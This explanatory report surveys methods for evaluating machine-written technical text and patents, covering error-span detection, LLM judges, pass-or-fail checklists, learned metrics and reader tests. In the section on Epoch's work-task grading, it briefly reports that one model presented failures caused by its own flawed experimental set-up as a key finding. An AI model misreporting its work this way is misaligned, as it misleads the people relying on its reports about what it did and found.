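| Check | What the program does | What it catches | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent terms | searches for banned variants; compares the names given to each part number | "lever 12" and "handle 12" | whether two unnumbered names mean the same part |
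| Abbreviations | looks for a definition at or before the first use | "NPSH" without "net positive suction head" | whether the readers know it anyway |
| Cross-references | compares each reference with the actual headings, figures and tables | "see section 4.2" after an editor has deleted that section | a reference to the wrong section |
| Controlled vocabulary | compares each word and its part of speech with an approved list | a banned word, or an approved one in the wrong role | whether an approved word is the right one |

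A controlled vocabulary limits writers to approved words, ideally with one meaning each. Simplified Technical English, from the aerospace industry, is a well-known example. If the pump maker's vocabulary allowed "torque" only as a noun, Text A would fail because it says "torque all four M8 bolts". The checking program has to identify parts of speech, because a simple search for the word would also flag "Check the torque again" in the approved reference. The abbreviation check needs a list of exceptions, or it will flag "Nm" as undefined.

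Rules have the advantage of applying consistently across a whole document. Many error detectors process one passage at a time, so they miss that an earlier page used another name. Even a model that detects an inconsistency may have no way to report it. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-4.1 mini to find errors and record where each begins and ends. An inconsistency between separate places may have no single position, and the system omits such errors from its list of marked passages.

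Structural rules can also catch errors that quality metrics are not designed to detect. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that translated documents with several models and picked the best version of each. For 1,191 documents with HTML or JSON markup, the translation had to keep the same number of paragraphs or elements as the source. A program that counted them rejected 37% of the candidates. The learned metrics that scored the same candidates ignore markup. In a manual, a lost element could be a table row or a warning.

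### Marking errors automatically

In automatic error-span detection, a program marks errors and their severity, as an annotator does under MQM or ESA. Most of the evidence comes from translation, where errors include wrong meanings as well as faulty language.

The result depends on how the test counts a match. In the 2025 WMT task, Lavie and colleagues compared marks character by character and gave half credit for characters marked in the right place but with the wrong severity. Suppose an expert marks "35" in Text B as a major error, and a program marks "35 Nm" as major too. Two of the five characters the program marked are correct, so its precision is 0.40 and its recall is 1. F1, which combines precision and recall as BERTScore does, is 0.57. If the program called the error minor, F1 would fall to 0.29. Marking the whole sentence as a major error would keep recall at 1 but reduce precision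 to 0.04.

The task covered 16 language pairs. These are the average scores in percent, with the human row covering only the 14 pairs that had a second annotator:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval, a model fine-tuned on past MQM marks | 27.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric that also marks errors | 21.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| AIP, prompted OpenAI reasoning models | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 |
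| Second human annotator | 47.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |

People do outperform programs, but by less than the averages suggest. The second annotator's 14 published F1 scores average 40.0, not 47.5. They are highest for Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where many translations were hallucinated or in the wrong language, dialect or script, so two people could easily agree to mark everything. Without those four, the second annotator averages 27 and GemSpanEval 10. For English–Chinese, the second annotator scored only 12.3 and AIP 8.9. Errors in a manual are more likely to be short and isolated, and even people agree least about how to mark errors of that kind.

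Kanojia and colleagues checked a smaller version of xCOMET on 1,409 paragraphs, using the translation of each that people had rated highest. xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while the human annotators marked 0.72. The number of errors xCOMET marked correlated at −0.14 with the human quality scores, compared with −0.69 for the number the humans marked. The human marks have an advantage in this comparison, because an ESA annotator chooses the score with their own marks still in view. But −0.14 is still weak, and xCOMET also tended to call minor errors major or critical.

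Some of xCOMET's extra marks may be real errors, since WMT's annotators overlook many. When Popov and colleagues compared groups of annotators, they also found that xCOMET-XXL and a GPT-4o prompt covered 81–85% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but only 33–44% of those that professional translators had marked.

Newer models do much better with the right prompt. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations. They used two linguists' marks as the standard and scored both the third linguist and the programs against it. A mark counted as correct if it overlapped with one in the standard, so exact boundaries mattered less than at WMT.

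| Who or what marked the errors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall of severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 65.3 |
| WMT's annotators | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with an older MQM prompt | 43.0 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with the new ORBIT prompt | 46.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 74.7 |
| ORBIT with three models, merged by a fourth call | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

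The ORBIT prompt doubled GPT-5.4's recall without lowering its precision. It combines brief instructions with two example translations, chosen to cover most error types and severities. Several experts had marked the errors in these examples together. The quality of the examples mattered. In an earlier trial with GPT-5.2, adding examples with WMT's sparser marks lowered F1 to 37.0, from 39.3 with no examples.

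The researchers chose the prompt and the models by their results on these same 600 translations, so the scores are probably a little too high. However, ORBIT also beat a second annotator on English–German and Chinese–English translations with MQM marks. On English–Italian translations with ESA marks, the three-model version found 70% of the errors, but its precision fell to 10.5%. ESA annotators mark far fewer errors than MQM annotators, so a detector's measured precision can fall even when it correctly marks errors they left out. We can't tell from these figures how many of the extra marks were right. A technical team that wants to know a detector's precision therefore needs its own experts to mark errors thoroughly.

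Agreement also depends on the kind of error. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people agreed with one another more than with models on most categories, though even their agreement reached an F1 of at most 0.51. Grammar was an exception, as Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Qwen3.5-397B recognised error-free passages better than a second person did, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did very badly. Recognising such passages is a simpler task, and WMT (2026) has made it a separate one in its 2026 evaluation campaign.

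### When fluent text gains marks for accuracy

When an LLM judge scores fluency and accuracy separately, the scores may not measure distinct qualities. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rate summaries on four qualities. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched people's ratings of a different quality more closely than their ratings of the same one. Its four scores also correlated with one another more than the human ratings did. Some correlation is natural because good writers tend to do everything well, but the human ratings already include that effect.

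The researchers then applied 18 kinds of edit, each designed to damage one quality, to 1,000 texts. Changing "Josh will call Brian" to "A call will be made to Brian by Josh" should lower the score for fluency but not for accuracy. Changing it to "Josh will not call Brian" should lower only the accuracy score. For each quality, they subtracted the average score after the edit from the average before it. The difference should be zero for any quality that the edit does not affect. Even GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, confused the qualities with one another.

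For the pump instruction, such a judge would score Text B too high for accuracy because it reads well, and would score a correct but clumsy draft too low. Averaging the judge's two scores would then count fluency twice.

Human raters can also have trouble separating fluency from content. Kann and colleagues found shortened sentences that one rater gave the top mark for fluency and the bottom mark for content, while another did the reverse.

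More recent evidence comes from translation metrics. Lavie and colleagues report that the systems in the 2025 campaign were still susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content. Kanojia and colleagues let two learned metrics choose the best translation of each of 3,277 documents, and about 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, often fluent Russian that the metrics preferred to a correct Kazakh translation. A penalty based on a simple language identifier removed all the wrong-language choices. These metrics are trained scorers, so the result doesn't show whether a current LLM judge would make the same mistake.

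One remedy is to tell the judge what to ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a long fluency prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt defines fluency as how the text reads, excludes relevance, factual accuracy, helpfulness, length and formality, and includes the rule that "a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly". Text B deserves full marks for fluency under that rule.

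The prompt also bases the scale on how errors affect a reader. A text with a few slips that the reader can pass over still scores 4 out of 5, and it scores 3 only if its problems make the reader slow down or reread. The judge must describe each text before scoring it and may declare a tie. Dense technical prose counts as fully fluent if it is grammatical and coherent.

That clause addresses a real tendency. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM judge of readability penalised texts with numbers and names, and that a differently prompted version reacted to scientific terms. This can be reasonable when scoring how hard a text is to understand. In a fluency score, it would unfairly penalise rare words such as "Tuvalu", which SLOR was designed to prevent.

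It is less clear whether the exclusions work. The prompt's verdicts agreed in direction with a human evaluation of 60 pairs, but one of the researchers did that evaluation alone. A more relevant test would use Hu and colleagues' edits. The judge would score Text B and a clumsy but correct version of the reference, to show whether each loses marks only for its own fault.

### How far fluency still separates systems

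In 2018, fluency was a good way to tell systems apart. The four systems in Kann and colleagues' data had average scores between 1.30 and 2.22 on a scale of 1 to 3. Large differences now appear mainly between models that a technical department would not need to choose between, because it would use only the ones trained to follow instructions. In Anand and colleagues' comparison, these models beat their base versions without that training on fluency about 94% of the time, by an average of 1.7 points out of 5.

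A coarse score barely distinguishes between texts that are already well written. Belem and colleagues tested a classifier that rates clarity, coherence and sentence structure, and its correlation with human readability judgements ranged from −0.17 to 0.14 across five datasets. They suggest that it put almost every text in the same class because nearly all were clear and grammatical.

Fluent texts can still differ greatly in how many errors they contain. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which small open models wrote generally fluent texts from structured data, yet 76–86% of the texts contained a factual or semantic error. In the paper's own tests on phone descriptions written from specification sheets, an LLM judge found an average of 1.05 errors per description by GPT-4.1 and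 0.49 by the open model Qwen3-32B, a difference that a fluency score would probably have missed.

Professional readers still notice differences in fluency. When the linguists in the ORBIT study compared two translations of the same text, they agreed on which was more fluent 70% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed on accuracy. A low fluency score therefore remains a good reason to read a draft, but a high score is little help in choosing between two current models unless the scorer detects differences in fluency as well as those linguists do.

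## Judging whether the text suits its purpose

The technical editor's objections to Text A showed that a draft can be fluent, faithful to its source and free of language errors but still wrong for its readers. However, "suitable" is too vague to score, because one editor may call a manual unsuitable for lacking a warning and another for explaining things every fitter knows.

### From "suitable" to a checklist

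It helps to first write down who will read the text and what they must be able to do with it. For the pump instruction, the requirement could be that a trained fitter who has never serviced this model can tighten its bolts safely without asking anyone. Each criterion then becomes a question that two reviewers would probably answer the same way.

*Required content* comes from the source document and the reader's task. Evaluators are less likely to disagree over "Does it give the torque and its unit?" than over "Is the instruction complete?" *Order* matters wherever one step protects the next. *Level of detail* depends on what readers already know. A trained fitter needs only "in a cross pattern", but an apprentice may need a sketch with numbered bolts. *Audience* also affects vocabulary and tone. *Legal and professional rules* come from a statute, a standard, a contract or a house style, and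 someone qualified to interpret the rule has to turn it into a question.

Some of these questions have a yes-or-no answer that decides whether anyone may use the text. Others are matters of degree. If a reviewer scores them all from 1 to 5 and takes the average, a fatal fault can disappear. These scores are invented:

| Criterion | Text A | Text C (no isolation step) |
|---|---|---|
| Required content | 5 | 1 |
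| Order | 5 | 5 |
| Level of detail | 4 | 5 |
| Wording for the reader | 3 | 5 |
| House rules | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Text C ranks first although following it could injure the fitter. Adding criteria makes this worse, because with one score of 1 and the rest at 5, the average of n criteria is 5 − 4/n, which rises from 4.2 with five criteria to 4.8 with twenty. Giving required content more weight helps only partly, as with critical errors. Tripling its weight lowers Text C's average to 3.3, which still looks passable.

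The safer procedure is to apply the pass-or-fail questions first and then, for drafts that pass, average only the matters of degree. If a draft fails, the reviewer gives it no score and names the requirement it failed. These requirements should be few, because if a reviewer wrongly fails a sound draft on 2% of questions, a list of 20 would reject about a third of sound drafts.

A checklist for the pump procedure could look like this.

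Pass or fail:

1. Does the text require the fitter to isolate the pump?
2. Does isolation come before any work on the bolts?
3. Are the torque and its unit the ones in the current service sheet (25 Nm)?
4. Does the text give the number and size of the bolts and the tightening pattern?
5. Does it require a second torque check after 24 hours?
6. Does the service sheet support everything else in the text?

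Scored from 1 to 5:

7. Is each action a separate instruction, in the order in which the fitter performs it?
8. Can a trained fitter who is new to this pump carry out each step without asking for more detail?
9. Is there anything the fitter doesn't need?

For question 8, a 5 could mean that the fitter can act after one reading, a 3 that some steps need rereading, and a 1 that the fitter would have to ask someone.

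Text B fails question 3 and Text C fails question 1. The draft with isolation at the end fails question 2. Text A passes all six pass/fail questions but loses points on question 7. A stricter department might decide that "With the pump isolated" is not an instruction and fail Text A on question 1. The department has to decide this before scoring begins, or reviewers will judge it differently from one draft to the next.

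### Pat-DEVAL: legal requirements as a scoring guide

The most important pass-or-fail requirements for patents are legal. Under US law, a patent description must satisfy *enablement*, meaning that a person with ordinary skill in the field could reproduce the invention from it without undue experimentation. It must also meet the *written description* requirement by showing that the inventor actually possessed the invention. An accurate, well-written description can still fail both requirements.

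Pat-DEVAL, the method by Yoo and Pan, uses an LLM judge to score descriptions that a model has written from a scientific paper. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

- *Technical content fidelity* is whether the core mechanisms of the invention are present and undistorted.
- *Data precision* is whether values, formulas and reference numerals match exactly.
- *Structural coverage* is whether the description has all the sections that the law requires.
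- *Legal-professional compliance* is whether it meets the enablement requirement and uses proper legal wording.

The first two are mainly faithfulness and coverage by another name. Suitability for the patent office enters through the other two.

Before giving any score, the judge has to write out its reasoning in three stages, in the same response as the scores. Yoo and Pan illustrate the stages with a paper on a computing method. In the first, technical mapping, the judge compares the paper and the description element by element and finds that the paper's "Dynamic Gating Module", which relies on a specific mathematical technique, has become a generic "filtering unit". In the second, statutory compliance, it checks whether a skilled reader could reproduce the invention. The paper sets a parameter to 0.01, but the description gives only "an appropriate value", which is too vague. In the third,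 formal consistency, it checks the parts of the description against one another and finds that the list of drawings includes a Figure 3 that the detailed description never explains.

To test the method, Yoo and Pan selected 146 pairs of papers and patents from a larger collection. They kept a pair only if the titles and abstracts were very similar and at least half of the authors overlapped. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description from each paper, and three certified patent professionals scored all 146. The professionals agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.764 and an intraclass correlation of 0.81. If the intraclass correlation describes their averaged scores, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.90 with those scores.

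Pat-DEVAL reached 0.69. G-Eval, a general-purpose way of prompting an LLM judge, reached 0.52 with the same underlying model, Qwen3-32B, and the best similarity metric only 0.23. Yoo and Pan also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. These are the Pearson correlations with the professionals' scores:

| Method | Technical content | Data precision | Structure | Legal compliance | Average |
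|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Pat-DEVAL | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Think step by step" in place of the three stages | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| No instruction to judge as a skilled person | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One overall score in place of four | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Legal compliance was G-Eval's weakest dimension and Pat-DEVAL's strongest. With 146 texts, the 95% confidence intervals for the legal compliance correlations are about 0.31 to 0.57 for G-Eval and 0.64 to 0.80 for Pat-DEVAL. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

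The legal knowledge in the prompt, which Yoo and Pan credit for the gain, probably explains only part of it. Replacing the three stages also cut the correlation for data precision from 0.72 to 0.45, even though checking whether a number matches the paper requires no knowledge of patent law. The first stage makes the judge compare the two documents before it evaluates the text, which should help with any kind of technical text. Removing one stage at a time would show how much each contributes. If the comparison accounts for much of the gain, a team that writes manuals could keep the first stage and replace the statute with its own checklist.

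There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.69. All the descriptions came from one model, released in 2024, so the test doesn't show whether Pat-DEVAL can rank different systems or judge the subtler faults of newer ones. Yoo and Pan tested their own method and describe no separate texts for developing the prompt, so they may have refined it on the same 146 descriptions. The 0.69 is also an average of four correlations, so we still don't know how closely the overall Pat-DEVAL score follows a professional's overall verdict.

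That overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimensions. Yoo and Pan acknowledge that legal validity is often binary but prefer the average as a holistic measure. The consequence is the same as for the pump, because a description that scores 5 on three dimensions and 1 on legal compliance averages 4.0, which is "High Quality" on the rubric even though a 1 is "Fatal".

The rubric gives a legal compliance score of 2, or "Mediocre", to a description that would probably require undue experimentation, but such a description already fails the enablement test. A draft that scores 1 or 2 for legal compliance should therefore not be filed, whatever its other three scores are.

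The same rubric also covers all four dimensions. Its description of a score of 3, for example, combines missing implementation details, small numerical discrepancies and inconsistent terms. A judge could therefore lower the data precision score because the terminology varies. Hu and colleagues found this kind of confusion between criteria in LLM judges. Separate descriptions for each dimension would make this confusion less likely.

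### Scoring claims, and drafting from an inventor's notes

Patent claims are short and highly regulated, so suitability is easier to split into small checks. PatentScore, by Yoo and colleagues, has seven components. An LLM judge scores six of them from 1 to 5: the structure of the claim, its punctuation, whether each part is introduced before "the" refers back to it, whether references between parts are clear, whether the elements are distinctive, and whether the scope is ambiguous. The seventh is BERTScore. The judge scores each of its six components ten times, and PatentScore uses the average.

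PatentScore's correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.819 on 400 first claims. One of the three experts was a legal specialist and the other two were PhD candidates in technical fields. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, both wrote and scored the claims. Any bias toward its own style would have raised all 400 scores alike and left the correlation unchanged, but the result still covers claims from only one model. The correlation was 0.745 with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 0.731 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

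Yoo and colleagues based each component's weight on how much agreement with the experts dropped without it. Using the experts' scores for the same 400 claims made little difference here, since equal weights give 0.818, though it would normally inflate the result.

The weights are a bigger problem. Punctuation has a weight of 0.171 and ambiguous scope 0.173. An attorney can quickly insert a missing semicolon, but the owner can lose the patent over an ambiguous scope. The weights reflect how useful each component was for predicting ratings of these 400 claims, and are a poor measure of the harm a fault would cause. A law firm that used PatentScore to approve claims would need a separate limit for ambiguous scope.

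PatentScore also doesn't check whether an invention is new. Its judge assesses whether the elements seem distinctive but doesn't search earlier patents, so a well-formed claim to something already patented could score close to 5.

PatentScore's 0.819 doesn't show that it is a better method than Pat-DEVAL, which reached 0.69. The 0.819 is for an overall score on one-sentence texts, while the 0.69 is an average across four separate scores on texts of thousands of words. The two evaluations also used different experts to set the standard.

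A whole patent application has to satisfy more requirements than its claims or description alone. In *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures*, Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026) tested models on writing both parts from the informal notes an inventor gives a patent attorney. Real notes are confidential, so they had GPT-5-mini turn 9,433 granted patents into plain-language notes of about 1,200 tokens each. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting applications with the granted patents. For 60 cases, a licensed patent attorney also compared pairs of applications, and a trainee practitioner gave a second opinion.

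| Criterion | Judge agrees with experts | Kappa between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 82% | 0.79 |
| Consistency of claims and description | 76% | 0.73 |
| Clarity | 68% | 0.71 |
| Legality | 62% | 0.65 |

The judge was least reliable on legality, where it agreed with the experts on 62% of comparisons. If each case contributed one comparison, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 73%, so the judge may have done little better than chance. The two people also agreed least on legality, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be points on which attorneys differ. Asking a second model would not have helped much, because GLM-5.2 agreed with DeepSeek-V3 more than DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the experts on most criteria. The two models agreed on about 85% of comparisons of descriptions and 82% of comparisons of claims.

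Different instructions may explain why this result seems to contradict Pat-DEVAL's strong result on legal compliance. Jiang and colleagues asked their judge to reason before scoring and to assess whether the text follows drafting norms, but they did not guide the judge through the statute. G-Eval, which also lacked the legal stages, was weakest on the legal dimension too. Both studies are consistent with the idea that a judge needs the legal requirements spelled out. Running the Pat-DEVAL prompt on these 60 cases would test this directly.

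Small differences in the judge's scores did not show which system experts would prefer. For descriptions, the judge gave Patent-MAF, the researchers' own system of cooperating open models, 85.4 points and GPT-5 85.1. The experts more often preferred GPT-5 on completeness, clarity and legality, and found the two about equal on consistency. They assessed extracts from the claims and the description together, and the judge had also scored GPT-5 higher on claims (91.1 to 86.7), so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but a lead of 0.3 points is not a good reason to choose a drafting system.

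The benchmark also leaves out asking inventors for missing information, which takes up much of an attorney's time. Its notes contain all the technical information that a draft needs, whereas inventors often forget something. A question to the inventor might be a suitable response to incomplete notes, but the benchmark rewards only finished applications.

### Grading against an employer's standard

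Checklists and rubrics break suitability into parts, while an employer can more simply ask whether the work would be acceptable from a member of staff. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has applied that standard to models on tasks from its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff graded the results against the rubrics they would use for a colleague's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

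The most recent results are from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026). The two models in the title roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee.

The October results show the reverse. The index placed GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both averaged 65% on the work tasks. A benchmark index is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two leading models for a particular kind of document. Epoch's test is also small and reflects the taste of one employer, and with so few tasks, one or two could account for much of a 17-point gap. A company that writes pump manuals would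 have to test the models on its own manuals and grade the results.

A score of 65% means that the output satisfied 65% of the rubric items, not that 65% of the work is usable. Hong and colleagues note that staff would have rejected or revised every output behind that score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report on that experiment could be well written, complete and correctly formatted but still useless, because its main conclusion came from a mistake in the set-up.

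Item scores and acceptance can differ so much because an acceptable document has to meet every requirement. If a document has ten requirements that fail independently, a model that meets each one 65% of the time will meet all ten in only about 1% of its documents. At 82%, it will meet all ten in about 14%, so a 17-point improvement in the item score makes an acceptable document about ten times as likely. Real faults tend to occur together, so the actual figures would be higher, but the item score can still rise a lot before many documents become acceptable.

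The Remote Labor Index uses the stricter measure, the share of freelance projects in which human evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. The projects include architecture, video and data analysis, so the figure is weak evidence about manuals. Newer models have also appeared since. The measure still suits technical text well, because a department either publishes a procedure or sends it back.

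Epoch has found one job that a model does well enough, basic chart-making, and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing solved tasks keeps the average score low even as models take over more work, so a team that tracks its own scores over time should keep those tasks in its test.

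### Watching people use the text

Ratings are predictions of how well a text will work in practice. Timing an expert who corrects the draft, or watching a reader follow it, measures this directly.

In a correction test, an expert receives the draft and its source and corrects the draft until it can be signed off. The time taken shows how much work the draft creates for the department, which is often what managers want to know, but not how dangerous the draft was. Text B is the dangerous one, yet correcting its torque takes one keystroke, while dividing Text A into proper steps might take two minutes. The recorded time therefore has to include checking, and the expert should record each fault. An expert who overlooks the wrong torque also finishes sooner, which makes the draft look better, so a second person has to check the corrected version.

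An invented example shows when timing editors' corrections is worth doing. A department produces 2,000 procedures a year and wants to choose between two models whose drafts have similar ratings. Each model drafts the same 40 documents. The two drafts of each document go to different editors, so that nobody has seen the content before, and each editor corrects the same number of drafts from each model. Corrections take an average of 12 minutes per draft for the first model and 9 for the second. The test takes 14 hours of editors' time, whereas rating the 80 drafts at two minutes each would take under three. If the difference is real, using the second model saves 100 hours of editing a year.

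Forty documents are barely enough to distinguish an average saving of three minutes from no saving. If the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of 8 minutes across documents, the 95% interval for the average saving runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 minutes. A department with 50 procedures a year would save only two and a half hours a year even with the full three minutes, so ratings would be the better choice there.

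In a reader test, people from the intended audience carry out the procedure while someone observes. For the pump, the test could use a training rig with no live supply, so that a fitter who forgets to isolate it comes to no harm. The observer notes whether the fitter isolates the pump first, measures the final torque and records every question or pause. The observer must also compare the result with the service sheet, because a fitter who follows Text B perfectly will tighten the bolts to 35 Nm and report no difficulty. The choice of readers also matters, because experienced fitters would isolate the pump out of habit and so hide the gap in Text C.

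A few readers can expose a common problem. If a wording misleads one fitter in five, there is an 89% chance that it will mislead at least one of ten. Showing that a text is safe takes far more people. If 20 fitters all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 successes without a failure to lower that limit to 5%. A reader test therefore can't replace the pass-or-fail questions on the checklist.

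Testing a text with readers is best used to settle questions that experts can't answer by reading. The editor and the fitter disagree about whether "With the pump isolated" is clear enough, and they would learn more from watching ten new fitters follow the instruction than from another round of ratings. Comparing Text B with the service sheet reveals the wrong torque in minutes, so finding that error doesn't require a reader test. Testing is easiest to justify for a procedure that thousands of people will follow, a procedure where a misreading could injure someone, or a template that will be used for hundreds of later documents.

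For patents, the natural test of use is the examiner's or a court's decision, which can take years. A team could run a quicker test based on the enablement requirement by giving the description to an engineer in the field who has not seen the invention and asking for a working version or at least a detailed plan. Before filing, the attorney should reconsider every passage where the engineer had to guess, such as one that specifies only "an appropriate value".

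## Building a model that predicts expert ratings

Experts can't rate every draft, let alone watch a fitter try each one out. Once they have judged some drafts, a quality predictor can estimate how they would judge the rest. A team can train a learned metric on the experts' ratings or write a prompt that tells a general language model how to judge drafts.

### Training a metric on experts' scores

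COMET, a widely used learned metric for translation, builds on a language model already trained on large amounts of text. As Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, the language model turns the source, the translation and a reference translation into one vector each. A small network then computes a score from these vectors and combinations of them, such as the difference between the translation and the reference. COMET-QE does the same without a reference.

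Training adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (expert's score − predicted score)². If an expert gives Text B a 1 for its wrong torque and the model predicts 4, the squared error is 9. A prediction that is off by one point adds only 1, so large errors influence training more. But the model can learn to detect an error like "35 Nm" only if enough of the rated texts contain wrong numbers, because changing one digit may barely alter a vector that summarises the whole passage.

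COMET learns first from quick 0–100 ratings, mostly by non-experts, and then from MQM scores. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained it, one pass through the quick ratings alone gave a higher Kendall correlation with human judgements on WMT data (0.324) than one pass through the MQM scores alone (0.285). Training on both in turn gave 0.333.

Google's MetricX-25 works similarly. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) adapted Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to output a single number instead of text. They also added artificial bad translations to the training data, including fluent text unrelated to the source and translations with missing content, because real ratings contain too few of these. A technical team can do the same by changing 25 to 35 in approved instructions or deleting the isolation step, then giving the altered versions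 low scores.

MetricX-25 gains little from reference translations. The version trained with references ranked 55.7% of English–German translation pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 55.0% for the version trained without them. For English–Spanish, the version without references did slightly better. This is encouraging for technical departments that have no approved text for each new task, although the result may not carry over to manuals, which follow their sources less closely than translations do.

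### Prompting a judge

A team with few ratings can start with an LLM judge. The best-known procedure comes from *G-Eval* by Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the judge first writes its own list of evaluation steps for a criterion. It then reads the text, and the software records the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score instead of just taking the most likely one. The result is a weighted average:

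score = sum of s × p(s) / sum of p(s), for s from 1 to 5

Suppose a judge rates the suitability of Text A and of a revision that makes isolation a separate step. These probabilities are invented:

| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Any other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Revision | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

For Text A, the weighted sum is 0.08 + 0.72 + 1.60 + 0.60 = 3.00. The five scores have a total probability of 0.80, so the result is 3.00 / 0.80, or 3.75. The revision gets 4.30. An ordinary prompt would probably have returned a 4 for both.

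The last step divides by the maximum score, which turns 3.75 into 0.75. On this scale the worst possible text gets 0.2, so 0.5 is below the midpoint.

The average can also hide serious doubt. If the judge gave Text C a probability of 0.4 for a score of 1 and 0.4 for a score of 5, the average would be 3.0. For a pass-or-fail requirement, the probability of failure is more useful. Some providers don't reveal probabilities, but averaging the scores from repeated runs estimates the probability-weighted average, as PatentScore does with its ten scores per component.

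Longer prompts don't always help. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, detailed instructions did not consistently bring GPT-4o's ratings closer to the experts'. *Adaptive Cost-Efficient Evaluation for Reliable Patent Claim Generation* (Yoo, Xu and Cao, 2026) tested whether Llama-3-70B could tell if patent claims were valid. Half the claims were valid, so guessing would score 50%. The model was right 70% of the time without examples but only 60% with two, perhaps because the long examples distracted it from the claim it was judging. Worked examples did help GPT-5.4 find translation errors in the ORBIT study, so each team has to test its own prompt.

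### PatClaimEval, a metric trained on comparisons

Jiang, Scherz and Goetz (2025) built PatClaimEval from expert judgements. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims*, they describe the 1,228 comparisons they collected for the Patent-CE benchmark. Each comparison contains the reference claims, two generated versions, and patent experts' verdicts on which version is better or whether they are equal. The verdicts cover completeness of features, clarity, consistency of terms, logical links between features, and overall quality.

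The differences can be tiny. In one example, both versions describe the same medical connector, but the worse one has "a annular edge" and lacks the usual "further comprising" in a later claim.

PatClaimEval uses Longformer, a language model that can read 4,096 tokens at once. It reads the reference and one candidate together and outputs a score between 0 and 1. During training, it scores both candidates separately, and the loss depends on the difference:

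- If one candidate is better, loss = max(0, m − (better candidate's score − worse candidate's score)).
- If they are equal, loss = max(0, size of the difference − n).

Here, m is the minimum margin by which the better text should outscore the worse one, and n is the largest score difference allowed between texts the experts rated equal. Suppose m is 0.2 and the model gives the better candidate 0.62 and the worse one 0.55. The order is right, but the lead is only 0.07, so the loss is 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13. If the two scores were reversed, the loss would be 0.27. When the lead is 0.2 or more, the loss is zero, so only harder pairs continue to affect training. If the experts had rated the candidates equal and n were 0.05, the loss would be 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02.

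Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each criterion and tested all five on 184 comparisons they had set aside at random. These are the Kendall correlations with the experts:

| Criterion | PatClaimEval | GPT-4 judge | Best word-overlap metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.400 | 0.377 | 0.316 |
| Clarity | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.371 |
| Consistency of terms | 0.354 | 0.276 | 0.307 |
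| Logical links | 0.419 | 0.350 | 0.346 |
| Overall quality | 0.477 | 0.277 | 0.326 |

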